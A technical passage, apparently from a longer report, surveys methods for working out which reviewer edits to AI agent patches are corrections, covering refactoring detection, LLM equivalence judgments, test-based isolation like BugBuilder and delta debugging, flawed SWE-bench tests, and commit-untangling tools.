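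RefDiff covers Java, C and JavaScript. On 3,248 Java refactorings, it had a precision of 96% and a recall of 80%. None of these tools lists TypeScript as a supported language, which is a serious gap for teams whose agents write it. Developers can, however, add languages to RefDiff.

A human diff often combines several commits, which could cause errors in refactoring detection. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) tested this by squashing commits before running RefactoringMiner. Precision changed and detection took longer, but both effects stayed within a range the paper describes as acceptable.

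RefactoringMiner's recall of 94% is measured only on recognised types of refactoring, not on all edits that leave behaviour unchanged. In *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?*, Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an existing detector on pairs of methods that do the same thing. The detector identified only 33.9% of the changes between them as refactorings. For instance, a detector without a rule for rewriting `not (a and b)` as `not a or not b` will leave that edit among the possible corrections.

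Kawrykow and Robillard (2011) looked for a broader group, *non-essential* changes, which don't modify the program's logic. Herbold and colleagues give the 2011 result as up to 15.5% of all commits, but the original figure appears to be a percentage of updated methods. If a developer renames a method, updates the eleven methods that call it, and fixes a bug in one of those eleven, the other ten updates are non-essential, but the commit still changes the program's logic. "Up to" also suggests that 15.5% is the highest value among several projects rather than a typical share.

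### Refactorings that change behaviour

A correctly detected refactoring can contain a correction. Suppose the web shop's reviewer had moved the offset calculation into a new function, `first_position(page, size)`, and corrected it there to `(page - 1) * size`. A detector would rightly report an extracted function, but discarding all detected refactorings would also discard the only correction in the diff.

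Researchers call a refactoring *impure* if other modifications are mixed into it (*A Survey of Refactoring Detection Techniques Based on Change History Analysis*, 2018). PurityChecker, an extension of RefactoringMiner, looks for such refactorings. It finds the original statements that the developer moved, modified or replaced, and checks whether the rules for that type of refactoring allow those changes. For example, the rules allow a developer to move `page * size` into a new function, but not to change `page` to `page - 1` in the process. *SWE-Refactor* (2026), which used PurityChecker to build a benchmark from Java projects, reports that the tool has an average precision of 95% and a recall of 88%.

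*Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026) checked by hand the messages and diffs of refactoring commits that had passed earlier automatic checks. It removed 62 commits, about one in nine, because they contained other changes as well, and kept 481.

An edit can also look like a textbook refactoring and still change behaviour. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) gives an example from TextBlob, a Python library for processing text. Its `WordList` class is a subclass of Python's `list` that converts each string added to it into a `Word` object. The class has its own `extend` method, which calls `append` for each string it is given. Rope, a refactoring tool, removed this method as part of an "inline method" refactoring. Calls to `extend` still run without crashing, because Python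 falls back on the ordinary list method, but they now add plain strings instead of `Word` objects. The diff shows only that a short method was deleted.

Oliveira and colleagues found 13 such bugs in Rope, and its developers accepted 12 of them. If a refactoring tool makes these mistakes, reviewers who restructure an agent's code by hand probably do too.

### Asking a language model

A language model can judge edits that no rule covers. The question put to it needs careful wording, because two versions may behave the same for some inputs and differently for others. Edit C, for example, changes nothing for anyone who requests 100 orders or fewer. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes in advance which inputs count, which effects to compare and what to assume about the program's surroundings.

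*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them labelled equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, classified 78.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairs that differed only in variable names, as in edit D, were the easiest, and the best model on those reached 91.5%. Models often mistook extensive restructuring for a change in behaviour. On programs for graphics processors, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones.

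Some of the models' apparent errors were errors in the labels. Kachroo and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for inputs on which the two programs in a pair would differ, then ran both programs on them. In 216 of EquiBench's 1,200 Python pairs, programs labelled equivalent gave different results. These make up more than half of the 400 "equivalent" pairs in which the programs use different algorithms. EquiBench had labelled those pairs equivalent because a programming website had accepted both solutions. In one pair, the programs add up the first decimal digits of a fraction. For 16 digits of 10/3, one program uses exact long division and gives 48, while the other uses rounded numbers and gives 50. A model that correctly called this pair different was marked wrong. The audit found no wrong labels among the 400 renaming pairs, so the result for renaming is more trustworthy than the overall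 score.

Patches to whole projects more closely resemble a human diff. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked models whether two patches for the same issue would pass and fail the same tests, without letting them run the project's code. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78.2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.8% when it had to fill in a template with what each patch changes and how each test would run. About half of the remaining errors were differences it had missed.

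One of their examples shows why the template helps. A patch to the web framework Django calls `format` to print a year with two digits. The same file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the patch crashes. Without the template, the model treated `format` as Python's built-in function and judged the patch equivalent to another one. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a similar mistake, in which a model accepted replacing `has_value` with `IsEmpty` after assuming what the two functions do.

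In a second test, Ugare and Chandra compared 200 agent patches with the projects' own fixes. With the template, Opus 4.5 judged 93.0% of them correctly. Comparing the text alone gave the right answer for 73%, using the threshold that worked best on those patches.

The 93.0% figure is based on a weaker standard than identical behaviour, because it ignores differences that the tests don't detect. Kachroo and colleagues examined 331 agent patches that had passed all their tests, so by Ugare and Chandra's definition each was equivalent to the project's own fix. The model flagged 109 of them as different, and running them confirmed a difference in 94 (28.4% of the 331). Nobody checked the unflagged patches in the same way, so the true share may be higher. A difference from the project's fix isn't necessarily a fault, since an issue can allow several solutions.

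Oliveira and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, could tell when a refactoring had changed what a program does. They gave it 217 diffs made by Rope and compared its answers with those of an experienced Python developer, who found a change of behaviour in 64 of them. The model flagged 91% of those 64, but a third of all the diffs it flagged were false alarms. It gave the same answer in all three runs for only 78% of the diffs.

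A stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, caught all 64 but raised 133 further alarms that contradicted the developer. Many of them concerned code outside the diff. For example, a subclass elsewhere could override a newly extracted method and change the result. Such warnings are often technically sound, but the developer had seen only the diff, so these 133 cases don't establish who was right. The whole project is usually available for a human diff, and a model with access to it can search for such a subclass instead of speculating.

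A model's answer that two versions behave differently is also easier to check than an answer that they behave the same. If the answer includes an input that should show the difference, anyone can run both versions on it. Matching results on any number of test inputs don't prove that the versions behave the same on every input.

### Unchanged behaviour doesn't settle the cause

Knowing that an edit leaves behaviour unchanged doesn't always settle why someone made it. Edit D reflects one reviewer's taste, but it would be a correction if the shop's contributor guide required such names.

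A refactoring can also prepare code for a fix. Jiang and colleagues show a commit to Google's Closure Compiler, a tool that optimises JavaScript. The compiler sometimes wrongly replaced a certain kind of function call, and the developer fixed this by adding an `if` statement that recognises those calls. The developer also stored an object in a new variable, `convention`, which both an existing line and the new `if` statement use. Jiang and colleagues count the variable as irrelevant to the bug, since the developer could have introduced it separately. But the developer might never have touched the existing line without the bug, so recording the variable as a matter of taste would be just as misleading as recording it as part of the correction.

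Conversely, some edits matter even though every test gives the same result as before:

- **Types.** The agent declares that `find_order` returns an order, although it returns nothing if the order doesn't exist. The reviewer corrects the declaration. Python normally ignores such declarations when it runs a program, but a type checker can now point out every caller that doesn't handle a missing order.
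- **Comments.** The agent's comment on `list_orders` gives the first page as number 0. A colleague who believes it will call `list_orders(0, 20)`, and the corrected function will then ask the database for orders starting at position −20.
- **Log messages.** The agent's code writes customers' email addresses to the log, and the reviewer removes them. If the project's written rules forbid personal data in logs, this is a correction.

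Whether the edit to the log changes the program's behaviour depends on how behaviour is defined. Kachroo and colleagues include log entries among the effects that a comparison can cover. *DiffTestGen* (2026), which generates tests to expose differences between two versions, compares only each test's output and the type of any error. If the test's output doesn't include the log, the comparison will show no difference between the version that records the email addresses and the one that doesn't.

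## Can tests show which edits repair a defect?

Besides changes to the variable name (D) and the quotation marks (E), the web shop's human diff contains three edits: the page offset (A), the module name (B) and the cap on `size` (C). All three change what the program does, but only A is a correction. One way to identify the correction is to apply the edits in different combinations and see which combinations make a failing test pass.

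### BugBuilder

Jiang and colleagues automated this for bug-fixing commits in Java with a program called BugBuilder. Its input is the project just before the commit (the faulty version) and just after it (the fixed version), with the tests of each. The old tests are the faulty version's own, leaving out any that already fail there. The new tests are those that come with the fixed version and fail on the faulty one. BugBuilder then does the following:

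1. It detects the refactorings between the two versions.
2. It applies the same refactorings to the faulty version. This gives an intermediate version with the new names and structure that still has the bug.
3. It lists the remaining differences between the intermediate version and the fixed one. A difference is either a whole line or, within an altered line, a single word or symbol.
4. It applies every possible subset of these differences to the intermediate version, and discards a subset if the code doesn't compile or an old test fails.
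5. It keeps a surviving subset as a candidate if at least one new test passes.
6. If there is exactly one candidate, it outputs that subset as the bug fix. Otherwise it outputs nothing.

In the last step, applying all the remaining differences produces the fixed version, so the full set is a candidate whenever the fixed version passes the old tests. If a smaller set is also a candidate, BugBuilder outputs nothing because there is more than one. BugBuilder therefore can't separate a bug fix from a new feature; in nearly all cases, it removes the refactorings and then checks that the rest can't be divided further.

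Jiang and colleagues tested BugBuilder on 809 commits from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs for which people had separated each fix from the other changes by hand. Judged by these manual patches, 47% of the commits contained changes irrelevant to the bug, and the irrelevant changes made up 37% of all changed lines. BugBuilder produced 324 patches, of which 308 were identical to the manual ones. Jiang and colleagues inspected the other 16 and concluded that the manual patch was incomplete in 12 cases and that BugBuilder's was inaccurate in 4, where it had failed to remove a refactoring. By that count, precision is 99% (320 of 324) and coverage is 40% (320 of 809). If only the identical patches count as correct, the figures are 95% and 38%, and they don't depend on the researchers' judgment of their own tool.

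The tests account for most of the precision. Taking the whole commit as the fix whenever it contains no refactoring produces 617 patches, 217 of which include irrelevant changes. Removing refactorings made less difference, since skipping that step lowered coverage from 40% to 36% and left precision unchanged.

Most of the commits on which BugBuilder failed also changed functionality in some other way, such as by adding a feature. The equivalent in a human diff is a correction alongside a scope change, which is the case we most want to resolve. Coverage could well be lower than 40% on human diffs, since they may not contain a fix at all.

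### Eight combinations of three edits

To use the same rule on a human diff, we can put R (the agent patch replayed on the new base) in place of the faulty version and F (the merged version) in place of the fixed one. Suppose the reviewer also added two tests, both of which run with 150 orders in the database:

- Test t1 asks for page 1 with 10 orders per page, and expects the first 10 orders.
- Test t2 asks for page 1 with 500 orders per page, and expects 100 orders.

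The project's old tests cover other functions and pass with every combination.

| Edits applied to R | Result of t1 | Result of t2 |
|---|---|---|
| none, A, C, or A and C | crash | crash |
| B | orders 11 to 20, fails | no orders, fails |
| B and C | orders 11 to 20, fails | the last 50 orders, fails |
| A and B | orders 1 to 10, passes | 150 orders, fails |
| A, B and C | orders 1 to 10, passes | 100 orders, passes |

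The four combinations without B crash on the old module name. Only {A, B} and {A, B, C} pass a new test. Because there are two candidates, BugBuilder's rule returns nothing.

This answer is at least safe, but it depends on how the reviewer wrote the tests. If t1 and t2 were two checks in a single test function, only {A, B, C} would pass it. The rule would then have one candidate and would count the cap on `size` as part of the bug fix.

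The remedy is to select the tests before running them. A test can be evidence of a correction only if its expected result follows from the specification. The expected result of t1 follows from the issue, but the 100 orders in t2 come from the maintainer's later comment, so t2 has to be excluded.

With t1 alone, {A, B} and {A, B, C} both still pass. We therefore also have to replace the requirement for a single candidate with a rule that selects the smallest passing set, which is {A, B}.

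B is still there because nothing runs on the new base without it. Running t1 on both bases separates all three edits, because t1 needs A and B to pass on the new base, needs only A on the old base, and doesn't need C on either.

The smallest set of edits that passes a test can leave out part of the repair, though. In one of the 12 disputed cases, from the library Apache Commons Codec, five methods couldn't handle an empty input, and the developers made the same repair in each. The manual patch in Defects4J included only the first. BugBuilder kept all five, so by its own rule no smaller set passed a new test. If the only test had called just the first method, the smallest passing set would have contained only the repair to that method. Finding the whole repair this way therefore requires writing a test for each thing the issue asks for and combining the sets that the tests produce.

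### Delta debugging

A set of *n* edits has 2^*n* subsets. Three edits give 8 subsets, but 20 give 1,048,576, and testing them all at ten seconds each would take about four months. BugBuilder timed out after 40 minutes on around 34% of the commits. It worked well on commits with up to about thirty changed lines.

Delta debugging finds a small sufficient set of edits without trying every subset. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced it for the opposite problem of finding which of many changes broke a working program. In a few hours, the prototype traced one such failure to a single change among 178,000 changed lines of the debugger GDB. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) used the same algorithm to isolate the part of an input that makes a program fail.

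*Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) describes ddmin, the usual version of the algorithm. Applied to edits, ddmin starts from the full set, which passes the test, and splits it in half. If one half passes by itself, ddmin discards the other half and continues. If neither does, it cuts the set into smaller pieces and tries each piece alone, then everything except that piece. It stops when the pieces are single edits and it can't drop any of them without failing the test.

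In the web shop, the algorithm might split {A, B, C} into {A, B} and {C}. The first half passes t1, so the algorithm drops C after one run. It then tries A alone, which crashes, and B alone, which returns the wrong orders. The result after three runs is {A, B}.

According to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022), ddmin needs at most *n*² + 3*n* test runs. For 20 edits that is 460 runs, or about 77 minutes at ten seconds each. This saves time but guarantees only a *1-minimal* result, which means that removing any one edit makes the test fail, but removing two together might not.

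This can go wrong with edit D, the renaming, if nobody removes it beforehand and the tool treats its two lines as separate edits. Undoing the new name on only one line crashes the program, because the function then fills `orders` and reads `rows`, or the reverse. Undoing it on both lines works. The algorithm can therefore stop at a set that contains A, B and both halves of D, and report a style edit as part of the repair.

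The underlying problem is that delta debugging assumes monotonicity, which here means that if a set of edits passes the test, every larger set passes too. The assumption fails in this example because {A, B} passes t1, but {A, B} with half of D crashes. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) saves further runs by estimating during the search how well the assumption holds. For human diffs, it probably helps more to remove refactorings first, as BugBuilder does, and to keep all the lines of one renaming together.

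### Generating tests that expose a difference

All of this requires a test that fails on the agent's version. A reviewer who repairs a line by hand may not write one, but a language model can try to.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, built a tool for this called PatchDiff. It takes two patches for the same issue, one from an agent and one from the project's developers, and looks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other:

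1. It runs the existing tests and records which functions they call on the way to the code that either patch changed. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly.
2. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for ten test files that should tell the patches apart.
3. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model gets up to two chances to repair the tests so that they pass with the developers' patch.
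4. It discards tests that exercise something other than the chosen function, and tests whose results aren't stable.

Wang and colleagues applied PatchDiff to 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. It found differences from the developers' patches in 29.6% of them. Kachroo and colleagues confirmed a similar share using a newer model on other patches. On 133 of the 877 patches, two general-purpose test generators found no differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56.

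Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently, using the issue, the project's code and all the test results. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 (66.2%) were correct.

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point in a certain mode. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also let through coordinates that really are imaginary. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with imaginary coordinates and checks that SymPy raises an error. If a reviewer had restored the check, the edit would be a correction, because the rule was already in the code the agent started from.

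In the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure to a file crashed because its `canvas` attribute can't be saved. The agent's patch leaves `canvas` empty when the figure is reloaded, while the developers' patch keeps it accessible. The issue doesn't specify which behavior is right, so a reviewer's edit from one to the other couldn't be called a correction.

For a human diff, one would give PatchDiff R and F. It could produce t2 as easily as t1, since the model repairs each test until it passes with the reference version. The expected results therefore include every requirement that people added during review. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that reference code is evidence of what people intended, but some of its details are incidental choices. Somebody still has to compare the generated test's expected result with the issue.

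### Missing and flaky tests

Passing tests proves little if the tests don't reach the code that the patch broke. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' test files, they found that 7.8% of the patches that had counted as solutions had broken something else. One patch changed how Django encodes session data, so an existing function could no longer decode it. *UTBoost* (2025) generated additional tests and found that the original tests were insufficient for 26 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

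Tests that were in the project before the agent started are particularly good evidence. If such a test passes on the original code but fails with the agent's patch, the agent broke an existing requirement that it could have read. An edit that makes the test pass again is a correction, unless the issue asked for the old behaviour to change.

This also applies to tests of coding conventions. Wang and colleagues were interested in what the code does, so they left out patches that failed only for reasons such as trailing spaces. But these failures matter in a human diff, because an edit that repairs one is a correction, like the Prettier formatting fix.

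If no test fails on the agent patch, the tests don't show why an edit was made. The reviewer may have repaired the page offset without writing t1, in which case BugBuilder's rule would find no candidate. Counting every edit that no test requires as a matter of taste would overrate the agent, because repairs of defects that the test suite misses would be counted as style edits.

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose the web shop's database returns orders with the same timestamp in random order, so t1 occasionally fails. If t1 fails by chance on {A, B} but passes on {A, B, C}, BugBuilder's rule is left with one candidate and wrongly returns {A, B, C} instead of safely returning nothing.

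The usual defence against tests that fail at random is to repeat the runs. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because a test that fails at random in one run out of ten, whatever the code, has a 12% chance of passing 20 times in a row and about a 21% chance of meeting the condition. For sorting edits, it would be better to require the test to fail all 20 times with the other version, since most real defects cause a failure every time.

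The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Wu and colleagues describe an early benchmark for automatic repair in which the program being repaired was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

### Tests that require too much

A test can also fail a patch that meets every requirement in the issue. SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. Each of its tasks includes some developers' tests that must fail before the fix and pass after it, and others that must pass both before and after.

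Those tests were often unfair in the original SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers examined 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people reviewing each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for issues that left too much open. A single serious complaint was enough to flag a task, so these shares are on the high side. One task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, was about an option that the program ignored. Its test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the library's developers had chosen while discussing their fix. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of tasks flagged for these or other problems and chose 500 of the rest.

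Even the tasks selected for SWE-bench Verified include many with bad tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for something the description didn't mention.

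The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model had trouble with. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are flawed, and nobody knows how many of the unaudited ones are. OpenAI has an interest in how its models score, but Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Two tasks from the audit show what such tests would do to attribution:

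- In Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the developers' fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name isn't in the issue. An agent patch without it fails before a single check has run, and a reviewer who merely renamed the agent's function would appear to have repaired a defect.
- In SymPy, one pull request fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod`. The task describes one of them and the tests cover all three. This is the same situation as t2, in which a test checks a requirement that the agent never received.

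OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. It explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests may not suit other solutions to the same problem. Likewise, reviewers who add tests while editing an agent's patch write them to validate the edited version, so the merged version is almost guaranteed to pass.

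Having an agent write the tests doesn't avoid this. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 combinations of models and agent software write tests for 619 issues, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that the benchmarks' official tests had already classified as correct or incorrect. The tests from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Those from Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.47% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests that reproduced the problem and classified every patch correctly for only 9.21% of the issues, and no other model did better.

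That last figure is a harsh measure because each issue had about 133 patches and one wrong verdict was enough to fail. Lu and colleagues had also removed the issues that were easy for most models. The 50.20% matters more here because if tests like these decided which edits are corrections, many sound agent patches would fail them, and the reviewer's edits would look like repairs whenever the merged version happened to pass.

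One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests covers a bug that stopped the web server Caddy from starting when its `default_bind` setting contained several addresses. The test correctly fails on the faulty version and passes with the developers' fix. But it also requires an error message when the setting is empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejects a patch that the official tests accept. A person who compares the test with the issue can spot the extra requirement and delete that check, and the test would still reproduce the reported failure.

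## Can language models sort a mixed diff by purpose?

If no test covers an edit, somebody has to read the code to work out the edit's purpose. A language model can do this for thousands of edits, and it can read the issue and review comments as well as the diff. Researchers have given models two separate tasks: dividing a mixed diff into groups that each serve one purpose, and naming the purpose of a change.

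### Untangling as clustering

Dividing a diff is a clustering problem in which each changed statement is assigned to exactly one group. There are 52 ways to group five statements and 115,975 ways to group ten, so programs don't compare them all. A common approach is to estimate how closely each pair of statements is related, then merge the closest ones step by step until the remaining groups are too different.

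The methods differ mainly in how they define closeness between changes. Herzig and Zeller's early program used hand-written rules to rate how likely two changes were to belong together. Rules of this kind typically use the number of lines between two changes, the similarity of their text, and how often earlier commits changed the same code together.

Later programs build a dependency graph. Each statement is a node, and an edge joins two statements if one uses a value that the other sets, or controls whether the other runs. Flexeme combines the graphs of the old and new versions and clusters the statements. SmartCommit instead builds its graph from hunks and lets the developer adjust the groups. UTANGO trains a neural network on the graph to represent each statement as a list of numbers that reflects its surroundings, and groups statements with similar lists. It then looks for near-copies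 of code, which often change for the same reason without depending on each other.

Dependencies are a poor guide to purpose in the web shop diff. The cap (C) sets `size`, the offset line (A) uses `size`, the line that fetches the orders (B and D) uses the offset, and the `return` line (D) uses the orders. A program that relied on dependencies alone would put all four lines in one group and the quotation marks (E) in another, which is how the diff program's two hunks already divide them.

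A record of how the developer worked can help sort a mixed diff. EpiceaUntangler, a program by Dias and colleagues, used the time between edits, among other clues. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün, 2026) gives the program's median accuracy as 91%. But it needs a recording from the developer's editor, which few projects have.

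### ColaUntangle

*LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes that belong together without depending on each other. In one commit to the search engine Elasticsearch, a test creates a new index in one loop, queries it in a second and deletes it in a third. The three statements serve one purpose, but no variable connects them, so a dependency graph has no edge between them. In two C# projects, 71% and 62% of the sampled commits contained such changes.

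Their system, ColaUntangle, uses three agents, which here means language models with fixed roles:

- The *explicit* agent looks for dependencies. Besides the diff, it receives a graph of the changed statements only. If a chain of unchanged statements connects two of them, a shortcut edge replaces the chain.
- The *implicit* agent looks for similar meaning, similar text, and cosmetic edits such as formatting. Its graph also includes the unchanged statements directly connected to the changed ones.
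- The *reviewer* agent combines the two proposals into one grouping. The other two then accept it or object with reasons, and the reviewer revises it, for at most three rounds.

The first two agents initially disagreed on 48.9% of the commits. ColaUntangle correctly grouped 72% of the changed statements in a C# data set and 69% in a Java data set. HD-GNN, the best of the earlier programs, correctly grouped 50% and 38%.

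Much of that gain comes from the language model itself. The same model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 60% and 59% with a single prompt and no graphs or discussion. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results, since ColaUntangle did almost as well (70% and 66%) on commits made after the model's release.

### Atomizer

*ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which changes depend on each other but have different purposes. One commit to the shadow-maint project removes `const` from the declaration of the variable `pw` to stop a compiler warning. It also corrects a call to `getspnam` that should have been `getpwnam`. Both edits involve `pw`, so a dependency graph links them.

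Atomizer works in four steps, again with one agent for each:

1. The *purifier* collects changed statements that depend on each other into units, and adds the few unchanged statements that a reader needs to understand them.
2. The *profiler* describes each unit in a fixed order: what changed in the text, how this affects the program, and why the developer wanted it. It ends with a category, such as bug fix, feature or refactoring, and a one-sentence summary.
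3. The *grouper* takes the units one at a time. It compares each unit with the existing groups of the same category, and either adds it to the group whose summary fits best or starts a new group.
4. The *reviewer* looks for the largest set of units in each group that a single purpose can explain. If any unit falls outside that set, the reviewer rejects the group and the grouper has to place the unit elsewhere. This continues for up to three rounds.

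For example, the grouper might put both edits to `pw` together because they are both fixes. The reviewer would reject that group, since a compiler warning and a wrong function name are different problems.

On the C# data, Atomizer correctly assigned an average of 57% of changed nodes (the changed statements in the code's graph), compared with 50.5% for HD-GNN. The gap widened to about 16 percentage points for the largest commits. Atomizer's accuracy fell to 49.8% without the what-how-why prompt and to 51.2% without the reviewer.

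The first step could cause a problem in the web shop. The four lines in `list_orders` depend on each other, so the purifier would group them into one unit before any model had classified them by purpose. The later steps couldn't split them because they only move whole units. Taken literally, the same rule would also join the two edits to `pw`, so Atomizer may apply it less strictly than the description suggests.

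### How far to trust the scores

| Method | Basis | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Zeller | hand-written rules | 28% | 23% |
| Flexeme | dependency graph | 34% | not tested |
| SmartCommit | graph of hunks | not tested | 30% |
| UTANGO | graph neural network | 46% | 34% |
| HD-GNN | graph neural network | 50% | 38% |
| One prompt to DeepSeek-V3 | language model | 60% | 59% |
| ColaUntangle | three agents | 72% | 69% |
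| Atomizer | four agents | 57% | shown only in a chart |

The last row comes from Zhu and colleagues and the others from Hou and colleagues. All figures are shares of changed statements. Both papers also report accuracy over all statements, which reaches 96.7% for Atomizer but is much less informative. For example, if a commit's code has 95 unchanged statements and 5 changed ones, a program that gets all the unchanged statements and 3 of the changed ones right has an accuracy of 60% on changed statements and 98% overall.

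In the table, Atomizer scores lower than a single prompt, but the two papers' results may not be comparable. Neither group tested the other's system, and the test commits may differ. Zhu and colleagues describe testing on the newest tenth of each project's commits, but their breakdown by size covers all 1,612 commits in the data set. The choice of model doesn't explain the gap in scores, because Atomizer reached only 56.4% with DeepSeek-V3.

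A larger problem is that both data sets are artificial. They combine commits that supposedly had one purpose each, two or three at a time for C# and up to 32 for Java, and use the original commits as the answer key. This key assigns each changed statement to a single group, so it can't represent a line like the one in the web shop that contains both B and D.

The key also contains mistakes. Hou and colleagues examined 50 of ColaUntangle's errors and found 17 in which a supposedly single-purpose commit was mixed. In another 11, two of the joined commits made nearly the same change, and in 5 more, the logic of the joined commits belonged together. ColaUntangle's answer was arguably reasonable in all 33 cases. Conversely, a developer in their user study disliked a grouping that matched the key exactly, because it separated a bug fix from its tests.

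Zhu and colleagues also tested Atomizer on a small set of real commits labelled by experts, where it scored 61.6% for C# and 64.7% for Java. This suggests that its results on the artificial data aren't inflated, although the set is too small to be sure.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, object that joined benchmarks measure only how well a program reproduces one of several reasonable groupings, so they used real patches from coding agents. Their system, RucTangle, arranges the groups as a series of commits and checks that the project's tests still load after each one. If the tests don't load, it reorders, regroups or merges the commits. All 131 of its commit histories passed this check, while 20.6% to 37.4% of those from four other methods failed it after at least one commit.

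Loading the tests is an easy requirement to meet. For example, the web shop's file would load without edit B, because Python looks up `db` only when the function runs.

The researchers also asked two other agents to repair 453 agent patches that had broken existing tests. With RucTangle's histories, the agents' success rates rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and from 30.8% to 36.0%. RucTangle also showed the agents which commit had probably caused the failure, so the grouping alone may not explain the gain.

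### From groups to causes

A program that perfectly separated all five edits in the web shop would put the page offset and the cap on `size` in different groups, but the grouping wouldn't show which of them is the correction.

Atomizer's profiler gives each unit a category, but Zhu and colleagues score only the groups, so they don't establish how often the categories are right. The profiler also works from the code without the issue. It could describe A as "Correct the page offset" and C as "Limit the page size", and label both as bug fixes. It has no category for adaptations or scope changes.

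*Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*, by contrast, names the purposes in a commit without locating them. The researchers joined labelled commits into 1,750 artificial ones with one to five purposes each. The seven labels were *feat*, *fix*, *refactor*, *docs*, *test*, *build* and *ci*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to run on a single workstation, on 1,400 of the artificial commits and tested it on the other 350.

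They measured errors by Hamming loss, the share of yes-or-no label decisions that are wrong. In their scheme, the web shop's diff should get *fix* for A, *feat* for C and *refactor* for D and E. B has no obvious label because they dropped *chore*. A model that missed *feat* and got the other six decisions right would have a loss of 1/7, or about 0.14.

The trained model's average loss was 0.10, or 0.7 wrong decisions per commit. The loss was 0.16 for OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 and 0.19 for Qwen without the extra training. Commits with three or four purposes were the hardest. The authors warn that file paths often indicate labels such as *docs* and *test*, while *fix*, *feat* and *refactor* depend on intent. The average may therefore overstate how well the model makes the distinctions that matter most for attribution.

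### Did a later change repair the agent's work?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues asked a model whether a later pull request repaired a problem that an agent's merged pull request had introduced. Their search by file and time, which ignored routine files such as changelogs, found candidate fixes for 22.9% of the agents' merged pull requests, but only 4.5% of the merged pull requests had a fix that passed verification.

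Two people labelled 50 pairs of pull requests and agreed on 45, which the researchers used to develop a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8. The judge received the titles, descriptions, commit messages and diffs of the shared files. On 50 new pairs, its agreement with a human annotator had a kappa of 0.78, about the same as the agreement between the two people (0.77). The annotator confirmed 27 of the 30 pairs that the judge had labelled as fixes, a precision of 90%.

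Precision doesn't measure how many fixes the judge missed. The annotator checked only 20 pairs that the judge had rejected, while the judge rejected more than 2,200 in the full data. If one in twenty of those rejections was wrong, the judge missed over 110 fixes, compared with the 263 that the study counts.

Agreement was much lower when the non-fixes were split into "related touch", meaning further work in the same area without a repair, and "unrelated". Kappa fell to 0.46 for the judge and to 0.60 between the two people. So a judge may identify repairs fairly reliably but sort the remaining edits by cause much less reliably.

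A "direct fix" in this study isn't always a correction, though, because the definition includes repairs of incomplete behaviour left by the earlier pull request. The judge also didn't receive the original issue as a separate input. If someone had added the web shop's cap later, in a pull request called "Fix missing page limit", the judge could easily have counted it as a direct fix.

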